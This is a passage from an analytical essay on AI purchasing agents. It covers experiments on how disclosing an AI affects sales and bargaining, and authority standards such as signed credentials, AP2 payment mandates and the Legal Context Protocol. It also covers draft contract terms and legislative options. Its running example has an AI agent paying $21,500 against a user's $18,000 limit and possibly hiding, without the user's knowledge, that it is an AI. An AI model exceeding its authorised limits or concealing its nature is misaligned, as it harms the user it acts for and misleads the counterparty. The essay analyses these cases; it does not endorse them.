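The calculation depends heavily on how many sales disclosure loses. The best-known estimate comes from a field experiment on loan renewals that Luo and colleagues published in 2019. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) summarizes the results: undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones, but disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79 percent. If the dealership lost that many sales, hiding the AI would be worth $1,185 per sale. Even with the fine, more than one customer in five would have to catch it for disclosure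 to be more profitable.

That experiment predates today's language models, and customers have since become used to talking to AI. Tannenbaum's own trial, which ran from May to September 2026, suggests that a disclosed AI can now sell about as well as a person. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, some visitors saw the company's human associates and others saw an assistant that introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who started a conversation with the AI, 11.26 percent went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20 percent of those who started one with a human. In relative terms, the confidence interval for the AI's rate ran from 5 percent below the humans' rate to 6 percent above it.

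But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the assistant, and nobody registered the trial or independently reviewed its statistics. The people who choose to chat with an AI may also differ from those who choose a human. More importantly, no group in the trial talked to the same AI without the disclosure. The trial shows that a good disclosed AI can match ordinary sales staff, but the same AI might have sold more under a human name. The AI cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for a human. That gives companies a reason to use AI, but not to disclose it, because they save the money either way.

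The AI label still seems to hurt in bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three and asked them to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Humans made every decision, but each player saw the others labeled as "Human" or "AI", and nobody knew their own label.

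In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled as human. Most of the gap arose because AI-labeled players got worse terms, rather than because they were excluded. When human-labeled players faced one opponent labeled as human and one labeled as AI, their opening proposals gave the first about 3.3 points and the second about 2.4. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

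The most important result for Maya is that telling players the AI was acting for a human made little difference. The gap was £0.160 when the instructions described an independent AI and £0.148 when they described a human's delegate, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. If Maya's software would have won her $1,000 by haggling while passing as human, the same proportional penalty would cost her about $180. That figure is only a rough guide, because a three-player game with small stakes is very different from a van sale.

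Experiments in two other papers suggest that what a label discloses matters as much as whether there is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 percent of participants who saw no label still knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they could learn little from the words "I am an AI". Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion, according to the paper's subtitle. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two studies with a total of 2,012 participants, some of whom shopped with AI models that steered them toward sponsored products. Labels like those in online stores today did not seem to be enough to reveal the steering. A seller might therefore learn more from "I am trying to get you to lower your price" than from "I am an AI".

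Hiding the AI can be profitable without being harmful. Rasmusen compares a seller who unknowingly sells to a bitter enemy with one who unknowingly sells to a rich buyer. The first loses something he cares about, while the second only misses the chance to charge more, and the goods still go to someone who values them. If Ortiz would deal with an AI but offer it worse terms, he is like the second seller, and Maya's silence protects her from paying extra for no good reason. If he sincerely doesn't want to deal with machines, he is like the first.

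Rasmusen would generally enforce even a sale to the bitter enemy and leave the seller to add a clause against buyers he dislikes. Ortiz could likewise write "no bots" in his terms. The stronger argument for disclosure in an ordinary sale is that it helps prevent mistakes, because a seller who knows he is dealing with software is more likely to question a strange offer.

### Proving authority before the deal

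People can often fix a bad legal rule by writing a better one into their contract, but Rasmusen points out that this works poorly in agency because the unreliable agent negotiates the contract. Several new technical standards avoid this problem by having a person or company state the software's limits before it starts negotiating.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed digital credential, built on the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user issues the credential to a particular AI agent. It identifies the agent and the user and lists what the agent may do. The other side checks the signature before dealing with the agent. If Maya's software presented one to Ortiz, he would learn that she exists, who she is, and that he is dealing with an AI, which are the three facts he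 may not know in versions B and C.

The credential would also give Ortiz something from Maya herself, which apparent authority requires and he lacks in version B. South and colleagues observe that a limit in a prompt is one-sided because the other party never sees it. But if the credential stated the $18,000 limit, Ortiz could not reasonably believe the software had authority to pay $21,500.

But buyers don't want to open a negotiation by revealing the most they will pay. If the credential shows only that the software is authorized to buy a van, without a price limit, Ortiz can reasonably assume that the software may pay the going rate. Maya must either disclose her limit and weaken her bargaining position, or withhold it and risk a contract above it.

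Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, offers a way around this. It uses signed permissions called mandates. An "open" mandate records the user's conditions, and a "closed" one covers a specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how a purchase works when the user is away:

1. The software repeats back what it thinks Maya wants, and she approves it on a screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved.
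2. She signs an open checkout mandate, which describes the goods, and an open payment mandate, which sets the budget. Both are tied to her software's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them.
3. The software chooses a van, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout that states the item and the price.
4. The software signs closed mandates for that exact checkout.
5. The company that holds Maya's payment details compares the price with her budget, and releases the details only if the price is within it.
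6. The merchant compares the checkout with her conditions for the goods, and then completes the sale.

The merchant and the payment companies also issue signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. Maya's budget goes to the payment companies, and the software should show each company only the conditions it needs to check. The merchant therefore doesn't need to see her budget unless it also handles its own payments.

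With an $18,000 budget, the $21,500 payment would fail at the fifth step. But by then the software may already have written "agreed, $21,500" to Ortiz. AP2 blocks the payment but doesn't settle whether that message made a contract. Maya would be safer if the software also told every seller that there is no deal until the payment goes through.

The mandates can show that Maya approved a budget of $18,000, but not that the software described her wishes well when it drafted the mandate. AP2 also accepts signatures from approved agent providers in place of the user's own, and a mandate signed this way is only as reliable as the provider. The specification leaves others to resolve disputes, although its designers hope the evidence will help payment networks decide who is liable.

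Merchants and banks have a strong reason to adopt AP2, because it gives them proof when a customer denies approving a purchase. Users get a spending limit that the software can't exceed. A developer with unreliable software has less to gain, since the records would show whose mistake it was. In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which is developing it alongside a related standard from Mastercard. A private seller like Ortiz could use it only through a marketplace or payment service that supports it.

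The Legal Context Protocol, described in the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026), deals with the terms of the contract rather than the budget. Before paying, the software downloads the seller's terms, computes a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the document), and compares it with the one the seller quoted. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the terms, either side can compute the fingerprint of its copy again and compare it with the one in the payment record.

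The Legal Context Protocol's record proves which document applied to a payment, but not that the software had authority to accept it or that a court would enforce it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block deals.

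A company can also adopt the standard without getting the proof, because the May 2026 preview of Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only a link to the terms and makes the fingerprint optional. At this basic level, according to Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, a buyer who finds the terms and goes ahead has consented to them. But contract law, not a technical standard, determines whether Maya agreed. If a court asks what her software had authority to accept, optional terms such as an arbitration clause may not bind her.

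Sellers with long standard terms stand to gain the most from the protocol, because they can prove what the buyer's software accepted. It also protects buyers against a seller who quietly changes the terms afterward. The American Arbitration Association has an interest too, since it earns its income from resolving disputes and the protocol lets parties choose in advance how to resolve theirs.

Users have less reason to adopt a tool that identifies their software as an AI if the label gets them worse offers. They are more likely to adopt one when they have to, for instance because a marketplace admits only AI agents that identify themselves.

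### Draft terms for businesses

Two businesses that trade regularly can also agree in advance who bears the risk of an AI's mistakes. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft, dated May 28, 2026. Two companies could include the terms in their contract, or a marketplace could include them in its rules for business users.

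Suppose a courier company uses an AI agent to buy vans from a dealership. Under the draft, each side agrees to bear the legal effects of what its own system does and not to challenge a contract merely because no human reviewed it. Each also promises to configure its system in line with the contract. The parties can make an exception for "unexpected outcomes", and its scope depends largely on how they define that term.

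If the courier company's software pays $21,500 against a private limit of $18,000, the purchase would probably count as unexpected under a definition based on the buyer's own settings. Under a definition based on limits written into the contract, it would count as unexpected only if the dealership had agreed to the $18,000 limit. The draft also offers a definition based on what the parties could reasonably expect, which would leave them arguing about whether that includes a $3,500 overrun.

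The definition based on the buyer's settings gives the worst incentives. The dealership can't see the settings, so it can't prevent the mistake, and the courier company has little reason to prevent it because it can always get out of the contract. Limits written into the contract work better because both sides know them.

The draft also offers several procedures for unexpected outcomes. The weakest lets the courier company object and ask the dealership to release it from the deal. The simplest releases it automatically. The most useful requires the courier company to give prompt notice that it rejects the deal, and holds it to the deal if it doesn't. Under that procedure, the company can't gain by leaving its notifications unread, whereas Maya might under the law of ratification.

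No term requires either side to disclose when it is using an AI, but the parties can list the systems they allow. If a company uses an unlisted system, an optional clause makes it responsible for the results, requires it to compensate the other side for its losses, and removes its right to rely on the exception for unexpected outcomes.

### Three ways to change the rule

Consumers and private sellers rarely sign framework agreements, so a better rule for them would have to come from legislatures or courts. The simplest proposal is strict attribution, which binds whoever uses the AI to what it does, even if the result was unexpected. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law comes close, though it leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. Some businesses already impose a similar rule by contract. According to PYMNTS, retailers like Target treat an AI agent's choices as the customer's own.

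Strict attribution gives Maya a reason to check the software's work and protects Ortiz, who can't see Maya's instructions. But it gives sellers no reason to question obvious errors. It could also discourage people from using AI agents, since only 23 percent of US consumers trust AI to handle payments, according to PYMNTS.

Attribution with defenses corrects the first problem if the defense depends on what the seller could see. UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 works this way. Under it, Ortiz would lose a $215,000 sale, which he should have questioned, but keep the $21,500 one. Rasmusen would divide the refrigerator cases the same way. A defense based only on Maya's private limit would put the loss on the person least able to prevent it.

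A legislature could also take defenses away from users who hide their AI. A possible model is the European Law Institute's optional clause that penalizes the use of unapproved systems. It doesn't cover concealment, but it could be extended to do so because a user who hides the AI makes it harder for the seller to spot a mistake, and so should bear more of the cost when one occurs.

The threat would not always be enough to make Maya disclose. On the earlier numbers, even a complete defense against overruns is worth at most $70 per purchase to her, while hiding the AI might gain her $180 in the haggling, so she would give up the defense and hide the AI. If she stood to win only $300 in the haggling, hiding it would be worth about $54 and she would disclose. The rule would therefore work best for routine purchases with little room to bargain.

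It would also need an exception for errors that would be obvious even from a human buyer, such as the $215,000 offer.

Maya may not have chosen to hide that her agent was an AI, or even known that it did. None of these proposals would by itself make the developer pay, although the developer can prevent both concealment and overspending most cheaply. A legislature could hold Maya to her contract with Ortiz, except for errors he should have noticed, and give her a claim against the developer when its software breaks a clear limit or, without her knowledge, hides that it is an AI. The developer's terms of service could not exclude that claim. Ortiz would have a buyer, and the developer would have a reason to install the 50-cent check.

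Maya would still pay for a vague prompt or a mistyped figure, because she can prevent those more cheaply than the developer can. On the same numbers, the check and the overruns it misses would cost the developer about $7.50 per purchase, and it would probably pass most of that on to Maya and its other customers through a slightly higher price.
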